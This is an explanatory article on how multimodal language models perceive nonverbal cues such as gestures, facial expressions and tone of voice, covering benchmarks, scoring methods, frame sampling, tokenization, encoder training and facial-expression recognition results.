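# How multimodal language models read gestures, facial expressions and tone of voice

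## Nonverbal signals and the models that read them

Nonverbal communication is what people convey without words, through the face, eyes, hands, posture and the sound of the voice. A multimodal large language model, or multimodal model for short, is a language model that also takes images, video or sound as input. A user can show one a photograph of a frowning man and ask what is wrong, or play it a recorded interview and ask whether the candidate sounded nervous. The model will nearly always answer, but it is harder to establish how much the answer depends on the man's face or the candidate's voice, and much of the research on the subject is an attempt to find out.

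### The signals

A nonverbal cue is an observable movement, expression, look or vocal quality that can carry meaning without words. Facial expressions are the most familiar cues. For example, a man's eyebrows shoot up and his mouth drops open when he opens his front door and finds twenty friends in the hall.

*The Role of Gesture in Communication and Cognition* (Clough and Duff, 2020) uses baseball to illustrate several kinds of hand gesture. A deictic gesture picks something out, as when a fan points to home base while retelling a close play. An iconic gesture depicts what the speaker means. For example, a fan says only that the batter hit the ball, but his hand traces a high arc, and people who saw the gesture later report a fly ball. A transcript would lose this information because the fan's words don't describe the ball's path. An emblem has a fixed conventional meaning in a given culture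 and needs no speech, like the umpire's crossed and then extended arms for "safe". A beat gesture, such as a flick of the wrist on the word "runner", marks emphasis without depicting anything. A metaphoric gesture gives an abstract idea a concrete shape, such as a grabbing motion for gaining a run.

People can point with their gaze. When a diner catches the waiter's eye and then looks at her empty glass, the waiter knows what to bring. Posture and small body movements are less deliberate, as when a passenger on a delayed train bounces one knee or a job candidate touches his neck before answering. Paralanguage is the vocal part of nonverbal communication and includes tone, pitch, loudness, pace, pauses, sighs and laughter. "I'm fine" after a sigh and a long silence means something different from a quick, bright "I'm fine". Paralanguage also includes prosody (the pitch, rhythm and stress of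 the spoken words), which distinguishes "*you* paid for it?" from "you *paid* for it?"

### One cue, several meanings

In a meeting room where the heating has failed, Anna sits with her arms folded because she is cold. When the manager announces that a project will pass to another team, Ben, who built half of it, folds his arms and stops taking notes. Afterwards the manager leans in the doorway with folded arms, chatting about the weekend. Photographs of the three, cropped to the torso, would look much the same. A viewer could tell them apart by the temperature, when each person folded their arms, and what people were talking about.

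*Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models recognise states such as hesitation and interest, starts from the observation that one cue can support several interpretations and one state can appear through different cues. *Semantic Motion Anchors* (Suresh, Abootorabi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about hand gestures. Speakers who count off "first, second, third" move quite differently from one another but mean the same thing, while nearly identical movements can have unrelated meanings in different conversations.

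Reading a cue therefore takes more than one ability. *Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) separates three, called Detection, Knowledge and Explanation. Detection is noticing the cue, such as Ben's folded arms. Knowledge is knowing what such a cue can mean in general. The paper's reference, a body-language dictionary, lists 407 cues, most with several possible meanings. One meaning it gives for crossed arms is feeling insecure or threatened. Explanation is judging what the cue means for Ben in this situation, given the announcement and the abandoned notes. Sometimes a cue means nothing in particular, and the paper's benchmark, Motion2Mind, deliberately includes such cues.

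A single overall score doesn't show which ability failed. A model can miss Ben's arms and still work out from the transcript that he is upset. It can also describe Anna's arms perfectly and then report that she feels threatened. Knowledge differs from the other abilities because a model can learn it from text alone. People have written a great deal about body language, so a high score on knowledge is no evidence that the model can use a video.

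### From hand-coding to plain-language questions

Automated face reading grew out of a system for reading faces by hand. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen argued that people everywhere recognise a few basic emotions from the face (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust), a claim that researchers still dispute. In the 1970s they also published the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression down into numbered action units, each a single visible muscle movement. Raised cheeks (unit 6) and pulled-up lip corners (unit 12) together make up a happy expression (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Comprehensive Review of Multimodal Facial State Analysis*). The coder first records which of 44 units moved and how strongly, and only then interprets the pattern. Training takes about 100 hours, and coding one minute of video takes up to two hours (Skiendziel, Rösch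 and Schultheiss, 2019, *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*).

Automatic analysis of facial expressions developed slowly. *Face Expression Recognition and Analysis* (2012) dates the first step to 1978, and a 1992 survey included only two papers on the subject. Software first had to find a face in a picture and follow it as it moved, which was itself difficult. In the early systems, engineers chose which features of the image to measure, such as skin texture or the direction of edges, and a simple classifier sorted the measurements into emotions. From 2013 onwards, contests such as FER2013 supplied large sets of labelled faces from outside the laboratory. According to *Deep Facial Expression Recognition* (2018), this helped move the field to deep neural networks, which learn from the labelled examples what to measure.

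A specialist model does only one recognition task. FaceReader 7, a commercial program, locates the face, analyses it with both a classifier that uses about 500 key points and a neural network, and combines the two results to identify an emotion. Skiendziel and colleagues gave it recordings of 80 people imitating reference photographs of the six basic emotions, and it classified 80% of the expressions correctly. Conditions were close to ideal because the faces were frontal and evenly lit, and participants repeated each expression until it matched. Other researchers built specialist models for gestures and for emotion in the voice. All of these models sort their input into categories fixed in advance, and most use only one channel and no information about the situation. Facial expression models also identify only what the face displays. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*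 (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that task from inferring what the person feels, which a camera cannot observe.

General multimodal models are not limited to a fixed list of labels. *The Social Gaze of LLMs*, a review of 176 papers by Liu, Rabbani and colleagues (2025), describes a move from asking which signal is present to asking why it matters in context. A specialist model would return a label for Ben's face, perhaps "anger" with an intensity. A user can give a multimodal model the whole recording of the meeting, ask why Ben stopped taking notes, follow up with a question about Anna, and request the reasons for either answer. To match this change, newer training collections described by Ge and colleagues pair each face with questions and answers or a written explanation instead of an emotion label.

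Liu and colleagues found that the dominant design converts video and sound into text, such as a transcript, before any reasoning, which removes much of the tone and gaze the system was supposed to interpret. Explanations are also a problem, because a model can easily generate a fluent account of someone's expression whether or not the expression was there.

### The parts of a multimodal model

A typical multimodal model has three parts. An encoder turns images, selected video frames or sound into numbers. A connector, which some papers call an aligner, converts those numbers into tokens, the same units in which the language model processes text. The language model then processes these tokens together with the user's question and generates a text answer. Developers can train the parts separately. In *PsycheMME*, a video test of social understanding, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained only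 the language model of one small model and left its encoder and connector unchanged. Some models have no encoder for sound, so Hu and colleagues gave them a transcript instead. Two models in the same ranking may therefore have worked from different evidence, because a transcript leaves out sounds such as sighs unless someone has written them down.

### How to read the scores

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. When a test's categories differ greatly in size, researchers often report a macro average, which is the mean of the accuracies in each category. On PsycheMME, Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) led 17 models with a macro accuracy of 85.7%.

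Accuracy misleads when most of the material contains nothing to find. Suppose that 10 clips out of 100 show hesitation. A model that never reports hesitation is right 90% of the time and useless. A second model reports it in 20 clips and is right in 8 of them, which gives it an accuracy of only 86%. The F1 score ranks the two sensibly. It combines precision $P$, the share of reports that are right (here 8 of 20, or 0.4), with recall $R$, the share of true cases found (8 of 10, or 0.8):

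$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The second model gets an F1 of 0.53 and the first gets 0. Papers report F1 on a scale of either 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. F1 suits natural conversation, where signals are sparse. For example, 47% of clips in the video test set of Ravi and colleagues have no labelled signal.

F1 penalizes a closely related wrong label as much as an unrelated one. If raters labelled a clip with both uncertainty and hesitation, a model that answers "hesitation" alone scores 0.67, while one that answers "hesitation" and "confusion" scores 0.50, although confusion is close to uncertainty. Ravi and colleagues therefore use a variant that gives 0.66 of the credit for a closely related signal and 0.33 for a more distantly related one, and gives more weight to labels the raters were surer of. In their example, the first answer scores 0.57 and the second 0.80. Scores on this variant are not comparable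 with ordinary F1 scores.

Chance level is the score a model would get by guessing, and *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) distinguishes two versions of it. Guessing randomly among $k$ options scores $1/k$ on average, or 25% with four options. Always giving the most frequent answer scores that answer's share of the test, which may be much higher. Neutral and happy faces dominate most public collections of expressions, and if 60% of the faces in a test are happy, a model must score above 60% to beat chance.

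A human baseline is the score people get on the same test, and it depends on who they are and what information they are given. Five annotators averaged 84.8% on 300 questions from PsycheMME, level with Gemini 3.6 Flash. In *Social Signal Bench*, five trained raters averaged 38.9 out of 100 on a sample of the video clips, slightly below the 40.9 that the best general model, Muse Spark 1.3, reached on the full set in November 2026. This does not show that the model reads people better than trained observers, because the answer key pooled several raters who could see the surrounding conversation, whereas the five, like the models, saw isolated clips. Ravi and colleagues decline to rank people against models on this evidence. When the key listed no signal, the five still reported a signal more than half the time.

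The last yardstick matters most for this subject. A blind baseline is the score a model gets when the researchers withhold the image, video or sound and leave only the text. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B (February 2026) on PsycheMME with different parts of the input:

| Input | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 64.0% |
| Question and transcript | 67.0% |
| Question and video frames | 73.4% |
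| Question, frames and transcript | 76.5% |

The model scored 64% from the question alone, and everything in the recording added 12.5 points, so the last row alone might make the model seem better at understanding social scenes than it is. Movement added little, since replacing the whole video with a single frame from its middle lowered the score by about four points.

Models often answer questions about images and videos correctly without seeing them. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six image and video benchmarks. Without the visual input, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy, and they often described in detail images that nobody had supplied. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) found that accuracy without the video stayed above chance on all six video benchmarks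 tested, by 27.6 points on one of them. When the researchers also removed the question, leaving only the answer options, accuracy fell to roughly chance, so the models must rely mostly on how the question fits the options. Tests of social understanding have the same problem. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that a significant portion of the questions in Social-IQ 2.0, a widely used set, can be answered from the text alone. The builders of Social-IQ 2.0 had filtered out unsuitable videos but had not checked each question.

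If a model gets a high blind score, the test can't show whether the model uses the picture when it has one. The blind score also depends on how researchers measure it. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there, so asking for an explicit guess can make the blind score too low. Training a model on the test's own text raises the score further. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), this raised a blind Qwen2-7B's score by 17.9 points on a benchmark of spatial questions.

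Researchers can also remove one channel at a time to find out what a model relies on. Ravi and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model that they had trained further on their own clips. It scored 44.0 with picture and sound, 22.1 with the sound muted and 15.4 with the frames blacked out. The model clearly uses both channels, but the drops may overstate how much it relies on each, because silent or black clips were unlike anything in its training and may have lowered its scores for that reason alone.

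## How images, video and sound become tokens

A multimodal model processes only tokens, so a cue lost when a recording is converted into tokens cannot affect the answer. Suppose Ben records a ten-second video message for a colleague the day after losing his project. He says "It's fine, it's their project now", sighs, and shrugs quickly while his eyes flick to one side. At the usual 30 pictures per second, the file contains 300 pictures and a continuous soundtrack. By default, Google's Gemini models convert the file into about 950 tokens.

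Google describes Gemini's settings for developers in *Video understanding* and *Media resolution*, but Alibaba's Qwen models are a better guide to the internal steps. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains how a family of models without sound input processes images, and its *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) explains how sound is processed.

### Choosing frames

Gemini first samples the video, by default at one frame per second, so it uses only 10 of the 300 frames in Ben's message. Google warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate and lets developers set a higher one. Qwen3.5-Omni varies its frame rate to try to keep as much of the video as possible while staying aligned with the sound. According to *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025), most video models use only a few frames per second.

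An event that lasts $d$ seconds, in video sampled $f$ times a second, appears in about $d \times f$ frames. If the product is below 1, it is the probability that a frame catches the event.

| Event | 1 frame per second | 2 frames per second | 8 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture lasting 1 second | 1 frame | 2 frames | 8 frames |
| Nod lasting 0.4 seconds | 40% chance of one frame | 80% chance of one frame | 3 or 4 frames |
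| Glance lasting 0.2 seconds | 20% chance of one frame | 40% chance of one frame | 1 or 2 frames |

One frame of a one-second gesture might show the hand on its way up, at the top or coming down. If Ben's shrug gets a single frame, it shows a man with raised shoulders, who could also be cold. Sampling can also hide repeated movements, such as a head shake at exactly one full swing per second. A model sampling once per second gets the head at the same point of every swing, so the head seems not to move.

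Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of extra frames in *Improving LLM Video Understanding with 16 Frames Per Second*. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one at 1 frame per second and the other at 16. The second version compresses the 16 frames of each second into as many tokens as a single frame would take, so its advantage does not come from using more tokens. The researchers then trained both versions further on sports videos.

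| Task | Trained at 1 frame per second | Trained at 16 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics questions (accuracy) | 48.5% | 64.1% |
| Diving moves (accuracy) | 76.0% | 86.5% |
| Basketball, whether the shot went in (F1, 0 to 100) | 87.1 | 92.9 |
| Football, number of passes (accuracy) | 55.4% | 57.7% |

The gains are largest when the answer depends on the body movement itself. A few stills may not show which way a gymnast turned, whereas a model can often guess that a basketball shot went in from how the players behave afterwards. A shrug is more like the gymnast's turn because it is defined by movement, but it is far smaller, and Li and colleagues did not test conversational gestures.

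Extra frames were much less useful to models with no special training in using them. *Video Action Differencing* (2025) tested three general models, including a GPT model and a Gemini model, on fine differences between actions, and varied the frame rate on the easier part of the test. The GPT model's scores stayed within 0.8 points of its average at every rate, and the largest change was a drop of 5.2 points for Gemini at 1 frame per second. On tasks that needed detailed reasoning across many frames, where frame rate should matter most, the models did no better than chance. The two experiments differ too much for a clean comparison, but they are consistent with the idea that a higher frame rate helps models that have learned to compare neighbouring frames and does little for those that have not.

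Another way to capture fast movement without using a huge number of tokens is to replace the pictures with a skeleton, the positions of the body's joints over time. *Fine-grained Human Motion Understanding with Language Models* (2026) presents FiGMo, a model that takes skeletons as input. Its developers ran it at 5, 10 and 20 frames per second, with and without timestamps on the input, and the version with timestamps still performed well at lower frame rates. They also tested it on 20 kinds of action after giving it one example of each. It identified the action correctly 69.2% of the time from the skeleton alone, 66.8% from video alone and 77.4% from both. The skeleton evidently keeps some information that the sampled video loses, though a skeleton of Ben's joints would show his shrug but not his expression.

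Since September 2026, some Gemini models can also choose their own frames. Doshi and Lučić (2026) explain in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* that in this agentic mode, the model decides which stretch of a video to load, at what speed, and whether to load it as frames, sound or a transcript. It can go back to an interesting moment at a higher frame rate. The mode improved accuracy on standard video benchmarks by up to 7%. It would help with Ben's message only if something in the first pass pointed to the right second, and a shrug that falls between two frames gives the model no reason to look again. Google recommends the fixed frame rate for short clips anyway.

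### From a frame to tokens

Software next resizes each frame and cuts it into small squares called patches. A frame of 448 by 448 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide (a common size), gives 28 × 28 = 784 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of about a thousand numbers, which also includes information from the other patches. Qwen3-VL's connector then merges each block of 2 × 2 patches into one token, leaving 14 × 14 = 196 tokens that each cover 32 by 32 pixels.

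If Ben pushes his chair back until his face is 64 pixels wide and 96 tall, six tokens cover it when the grid lines up with his face. A face is about five eye-widths across, so each eye is roughly 13 pixels by 5 and covers a quarter of one patch, or 6% of the area of one token. When Ben turns his eyes 20 degrees to the side, each iris moves by less than two pixels.

Qwen3-VL processes pictures at their own resolution, so a larger picture produces more tokens. With Gemini, the developer chooses a level of detail, which sets the maximum number of tokens for each picture or frame. The table uses Google's token counts for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 to estimate how many tokens cover Ben's face, assuming the tokens are spread evenly over the frame.

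| Setting | Tokens for the whole frame | Tokens covering the face | Share of one token that an eye fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of 16 pixels, merged 2 × 2 | 196 | 6 | 6% |
| Gemini, video frame, default | 70 | 2 | 2% |
| Gemini, video frame, high | 280 | 9 | 9% |
| Gemini, still image, default | 1,120 | 34 | 36% |

By default, a photograph of Ben therefore gets 16 times as many tokens as a frame of his video. Google considers 70 tokens per frame enough for most action recognition and description, and recommends the high setting for reading dense text or small details, which would include an eye at this distance.

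The last column measures area, not how much information the tokens hold. A token is a long list of numbers, and it can record the direction of someone's gaze along with much else about its square. But the encoder has to detect that direction from a shift of only two pixels. Cropping the frame to Ben's face and enlarging it to the full height of 448 pixels would raise the count in the first row from 6 tokens to about 130. If the original recording was 1,080 pixels tall, the crop would also recover detail lost in resizing.

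Merging patches can blur movement, too. Li and colleagues compared the encoder's vectors for successive frames of sports video using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. By the fourth frame after the reference frame, similarity had fallen to 0.59, so the encoder's output clearly reflected the change. After a 2 × 2 merge that keeps only the largest values, similarity was still 0.88. At 16 frames per second, merging before the connector gave 60.8% on Video-MME, a general video benchmark, and merging after it gave 65.0%. At 1 frame per second, the order changed the score by less than a point. With the early merge, the model given 16 frames per second scored lower than the one given 1.

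Qwen3-VL's merger is a small trained network that can learn what to keep, so it may lose less detail. The model also takes vectors from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. The early layers of an encoder tend to hold simple local features such as edges, and this design passes them to the language model without using more tokens.

### What encoders learn from captions

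What an encoder puts into its vectors depends on its training. Both Qwen models start from SigLIP 2, an encoder that Google trained largely on pictures and their captions from the web. In this kind of training, called contrastive pretraining, a batch contains $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions. One network turns each picture into a vector and another does the same for each caption. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's vector ends up close to that of its own caption and far from the vectors of the other captions. OpenAI's CLIP made the method popular in 2021. With $v_i$ for the vector of picture $i$, $t_j$ for that of caption $j$, and $\tau$ for a number that sets how sharply the scores differ, the loss that training reduces is

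$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}}}\right],\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{v_i\cdot t_j}{\tau}$$

The first fraction is the probability that the system assigns to the right caption for a given picture, and the second is the probability that it assigns to the right picture for a given caption. The loss is zero when both are always 1. SigLIP drops the competition among captions and treats every possible pair as a separate yes-or-no question:

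$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(a\,v_i\cdot t_j+b)\big)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other pair, $\sigma$ maps a score to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts $a$ and $b$ along with the model's other parameters.

A photograph of Ben might appear in a batch with the caption "Man at a desk with a laptop", alongside two other captions, "Harbour at sunset" and "Lentil soup recipe". If the scores are 5, 1 and 0, the right caption gets a probability of about 98%, and the picture contributes only 0.02 to the loss. The caption would fit equally well whether Ben was laughing or in tears, so representing his expression would barely reduce the loss. His expression would matter if the batch contained two photographs of him at the same desk, one captioned "laughing" and the other "in tears", because nothing else would distinguish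 them. Random batches from the web seldom contain such pairs, and captions that say where someone is looking must be rarer still.

This argument from incentives predicts that an encoder will represent expressions and gaze less well than objects and scenes, not that it will ignore them. The later stages of training can make up some of the difference. The Qwen Team first trained only the merger, with the encoder and language model frozen, and then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens of text and images. It also used a model to rewrite captions from the web, because the originals often lacked detail. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the new captions describe details such as the attributes of objects, their layout and the context. A rewritten caption will mention Ben's expression only if the model that writes the caption detects it, and that model probably learned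 from similar captions.

Some encoders, most famously Meta's DINO models, learn from images alone. In DINOv2 (2023), two copies of a network receive different crops of the same picture, some with patches hidden, and training adjusts one copy to predict the output of the other. Because training doesn't use captions, details that people rarely write about, such as the edge of an eyelid, can count as much as the laptop. But the vectors have no connection to language, so the connector and the language model have to learn, from whatever labelled examples they get, that a certain mouth shape goes with the word "smirk". Developers have started to combine the two approaches. SigLIP 2, for example, adds image-only objectives to caption matching.

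### Sound, with and without a transcript

Qwen3.5-Omni resamples Ben's voice to 16,000 measurements per second and turns it into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands. A new column of the chart starts every 10 milliseconds, which gives 1,000 columns for the whole message. The audio encoder condenses every 16 columns into one token, so the message becomes about 62 tokens of 160 milliseconds each, roughly the length of a short syllable. Pitch and loudness both leave traces in the chart, a sigh appears as a smear of breath noise, and a half-second pause spans about three tokens. Gemini uses 25 tokens per second, or 250 for the message, and ten frames at 70 tokens each bring the total to 950. (Google also gives slightly different figures, 66 tokens per frame and 32 per second of sound, which come to 980.)

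A transcription pipeline skips these steps and passes on only "It's fine, it's their project now", without the sigh or the flat tone. Its one advantage is that language models handle text better than any other input. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* that models that take speech directly often answer questions worse than the text models they were built from. For GLM-4-Voice, an earlier speech model, the drop was up to 20% on several benchmarks.

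Encoded audio can preserve tone of voice, but isn't guaranteed to. The Qwen Team trained the audio encoder of Qwen3.5-Omni on 40 million hours of sound paired with text generated by a speech recogniser. This training rewards an encoder for capturing words, much as captions reward a picture encoder for capturing objects. The full model later trained on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material, and how much it learned about tone depends on what the accompanying text described. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) complain in *Empowering Long-form Omni-modal Understanding with Robust Audio Perception* that transcripts dominate the sound-related training material for models in general.

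Cui and colleagues tested how much information about tone of voice a speech recogniser's encoding keeps. They trained small extra networks, called probes, to predict properties of the voice from the internal vectors of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. If a probe fails, the information is either missing or hard to extract. They then trained a variant, WhisperPro, to transcribe speech while also keeping enough information, in vectors attached to each word, for another network to reconstruct the original spectrogram. The training loss is the sum of the errors on the two tasks. With the stronger of two kinds of probe, the score for pitch rose from 34.1 for Whisper to 50.3 for WhisperPro, and the score for loudness rose from 18.4 to 36.6. Transcription also improved, with word errors on a standard set of read speech falling from 4.4% to 2.0%. Even in WhisperPro, neither pitch nor loudness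 is close to fully recoverable.

Their language model, TextPro-SLM, receives the transcript as ordinary text together with this information about the voice. By default, the model averages the voice vectors over the whole utterance and places that single average before the text. This works for someone who sounds angry throughout, but it would blend Ben's bright start with his final sigh. Cui and colleagues also describe a design that inserts several voice vectors among the words, which should suit him better.

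Evidence suggests that models still handle sound less well than pictures. In *AVI-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models that take both, including GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Omni and several Gemini models, and most did better on tasks that depend mainly on the picture. All of these models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, and the tasks are mostly about objects and events rather than people's voices.

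### Lining up sound and picture

Ben's sigh means more because it comes with the shrug, so the model's input has to show that the two happened together. One method is to give every token a position number for time. In Qwen3.5-Omni, this number goes up by one every 160 milliseconds, and frames and sound from the same moment share a number. Yan and colleagues, who worked with the earlier Qwen2.5-Omni, also put matching tokens next to each other. They divide a video shorter than 30 seconds into half-second intervals, take one frame from the middle of each and pair it with the sound of the whole interval. Ben's message would give 20 pairs. The model then processes them in blocks of, for example, two seconds, with the picture tokens of each block followed by its sound tokens.

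In long videos, position numbers tied to the clock become large and widely spaced, and a model needs training material at many different frame rates to learn what the gaps mean. The Qwen Team therefore switched in Qwen3-VL to plain-text timestamps, such as "3.0 seconds", in front of each group of frames. Qwen3.5-Omni uses timestamps for its frames and also inserts them into the sound at random intervals, while keeping the shared position numbers. Gemini adds a timestamp every second. The timestamps use a few extra tokens, but a language model can already read them.

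No method of alignment can be more precise than the spacing of the video frames. At one frame per second, a model may locate a sigh to within 160 milliseconds and still have no frame of the shoulder movement that accompanied it. Sound also uses far fewer tokens per second than video. Qwen3.5-Omni can take in 256,000 tokens at once, enough for more than ten hours of sound or a little over 400 seconds of high-definition video at one frame per second.

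### Live conversation

In a live video call, a model has to process the input as it arrives. Qwen3.5-Omni splits the incoming stream into short chunks. The encoders convert each chunk and the language model processes it immediately, so most of the work is complete by the time the speaker stops. In the Qwen Team's calculations for a single user, the larger version, Plus, begins its spoken reply after 435 milliseconds when the input is sound and after 651 milliseconds when it includes video. With eight conversations at once, these delays rise to 955 and 1,980 milliseconds. The single-user delays would feel fairly natural in conversation, but two seconds is long enough for the speaker to read meaning into the silence.

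An encoder that works in chunks cannot look ahead. If Ben's shoulders start to rise at the end of one chunk and drop at the start of the next, the encoder processes each half of the shrug separately, and the language model, which keeps the earlier tokens, has to combine them. During training, the Qwen Team varied how much sound the audio encoder could use at a time so that it works on both live chunks and complete recordings. A live model also has to decide whether a silent speaker has finished or is only hesitating. Qwen3.5-Omni does this itself, by recognising whether someone intends to take a turn. Unless the system stores the original footage, a live model cannot re-examine a moment at a higher frame rate, as Gemini's agentic mode can with a recording.

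## Facial expressions

Most tests of how models read faces use still photographs of a single face that fills the picture. Ben's video message is much harder, because by default only about two of Gemini's tokens cover his face in each frame. The scores in this section are therefore close to a best case, and models will probably be less accurate on a video call.

### Three ways to describe a face

If a man opens his front door and finds twenty friends in the hall, a coder using the Facial Action Coding System would record four action units: raised inner brows (unit 1), raised outer brows (2), raised upper eyelids (5) and a dropped jaw (26).

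An emotion category describes the whole face in one word, here "surprise". The usual list has the six basic emotions and "neutral", and some researchers add contempt. Nearly all tests of multimodal models use categories, probably because a list of words is easy to turn into a multiple-choice question.

Researchers can also rate a face on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). If both go from −1 to 1, a rater might give the man at the door 0.3 for valence and 0.8 for arousal, and give Ben, frowning at the manager's announcement, −0.6 and 0.3. Scales can capture a mild or mixed expression that fits no word on the list. But anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, so they are close together on the scales. Some collections include all three kinds of label. Aff-Wild2, one of the collections that Ge and colleagues review, has 558 videos with labels for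 eight action units, seven emotions and both scales.

### From muscle movements to a label

Researchers link action units to emotions through typical combinations. With $S_c$ for the set of units that go with emotion $c$, a common version of the table has

$$S_{\text{surprise}}=\{1,2,5,26\},\qquad S_{\text{fear}}=\{1,2,4,5,7,20,26\}$$

A frightened face contains every movement of a surprised one, plus three more. Unit 4 pulls the brows down and together, unit 7 tightens the eyelids and unit 20 stretches the lips sideways.

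Suppose the coder sees units 1, 2, 4, 5 and 26 on the man at the door. One simple way to pick a label is to compute the F1 score between the observed units and each emotion's set. For surprise, precision is 4/5 and recall is 4/4, which gives 0.89. For fear, precision is 5/5 and recall is 5/7, which gives 0.83, so the label is "surprise". If the coder also notices a slight sideways stretch of the lips, surprise drops to 0.80 and fear rises to 0.92, so the label changes to "fear".

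The coder might have missed that movement or imagined it. The table also summarizes only typical faces, and people often make others. Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* that a scowl may come with anger but can also signal concentration or confusion.

EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* summarises a test of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Experimental and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on NimStim, a standard set of photographs of posed facial expressions. Fear was the hardest expression for the models to recognise, and they misclassified it as surprise in 36–52% of cases.

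### FERBench

*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents FERBench, the broadest comparison of multimodal models on faces, which covers 20 models. Its 11,072 images come from the test sets of four existing datasets, to reduce the risk that the models had trained on them. RAF-DB and AffectNet contain photographs of faces in everyday conditions, FERPlus small greyscale pictures, and SFEW 2.0 film stills. Each prompt contained one picture, an instruction to act as an expert in facial expressions, and a list of seven or eight labels to choose from. Guessing would score 14.3% with seven labels and 12.5% with eight.

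The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for seven of the 20 models.

| Model | RAF-DB | FERPlus | AffectNet | SFEW 2.0 | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.0 | 68.3 | 48.3 | 47.1 | 61.6 |
| LLaVA-Next-34B | 77.9 | 71.3 | 40.8 | 48.0 | 61.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.1 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.8 | 58.0 | 50.5 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 34.3 | 44.3 | 54.7 |
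| GPT-5 | 23.1 | 35.1 | 13.3 | 18.3 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9 | 34.6 | 12.7 | 19.5 | 22.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 61.55%, and three open models finished within a point of it. Size made little difference. InternVL3 scored 60.6% with 8 billion parameters, 60.8% with 38 billion and 57.8% with 78 billion. Extra reasoning didn't help either, as QVQ-72B, a version of Qwen2-VL-72B trained to reason at length, scored a point lower than the original. The larger models and the reasoning model should have scored higher if the difficulty lay in reasoning about faces, so the results fit better with the weakness of caption-trained encoders described in the previous section.

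Zhang and colleagues also report an F1 score for each emotion, given here on a scale of 0 to 100. Eleven of the 20 models scored above 80 on happiness. On contempt, 18 scored below 10, including six that scored exactly 0, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 20.5. Scores on fear ranged from 0.3 to 42.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between emotions to how often each one appears in training data. Their own collection of about 359,000 labelled faces from public sources supports this explanation, because 41% of the faces are happy and 3.3% show contempt.

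Frequency is probably only part of the explanation. Happiness is the only clearly pleasant emotion on the list and usually comes with a smile, so a model can usually identify it by detecting one. Anger, disgust, fear, sadness and contempt are easier to confuse with one another, and the typical sign of contempt is only a slight tightening at one corner of the mouth.

### Why GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered "neutral"

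GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored about 23%, roughly 20 points behind the weakest of the other 18 models. Nearly all their answers were "neutral". The scores reveal how complete this habit was. A program that calls every face neutral finds all the neutral faces, so its recall is 1 and its precision is the share $p$ of neutral faces in the test. Its F1 for neutral is then

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

GPT-4o's F1 for neutral was 0.371, which is what a program that labeled every image neutral would score if about 22.7% of the images were neutral. That program's accuracy would also be about 22.7%, almost the same as GPT-4o's accuracy of 22.9% over all the images.

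Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weak perception. They infer from the answers that the two models couldn't get enough information from blurry images and fell back on "neutral". Some of the images are poor, and those in FERPlus are only 48 pixels square. But the other models worked from the same files, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, got 67.5% on FERPlus. OpenAI's models have also scored far higher on these datasets in other studies. *Facial-R1* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for GPT-4o without further training, and *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) includes scores for GPT-4o's predecessor, GPT-4V.

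| Collection | GPT-4o in FERBench | GPT-4o, tested by Wu and colleagues | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 22.9% | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| AffectNet | 12.7% | 48.9% | 42.8% |
| SFEW 2.0 | 19.5% | – | 57.2% |
| FERPlus, or FER2013 (the same pictures with older labels) | 34.6% | 61.1% | – |

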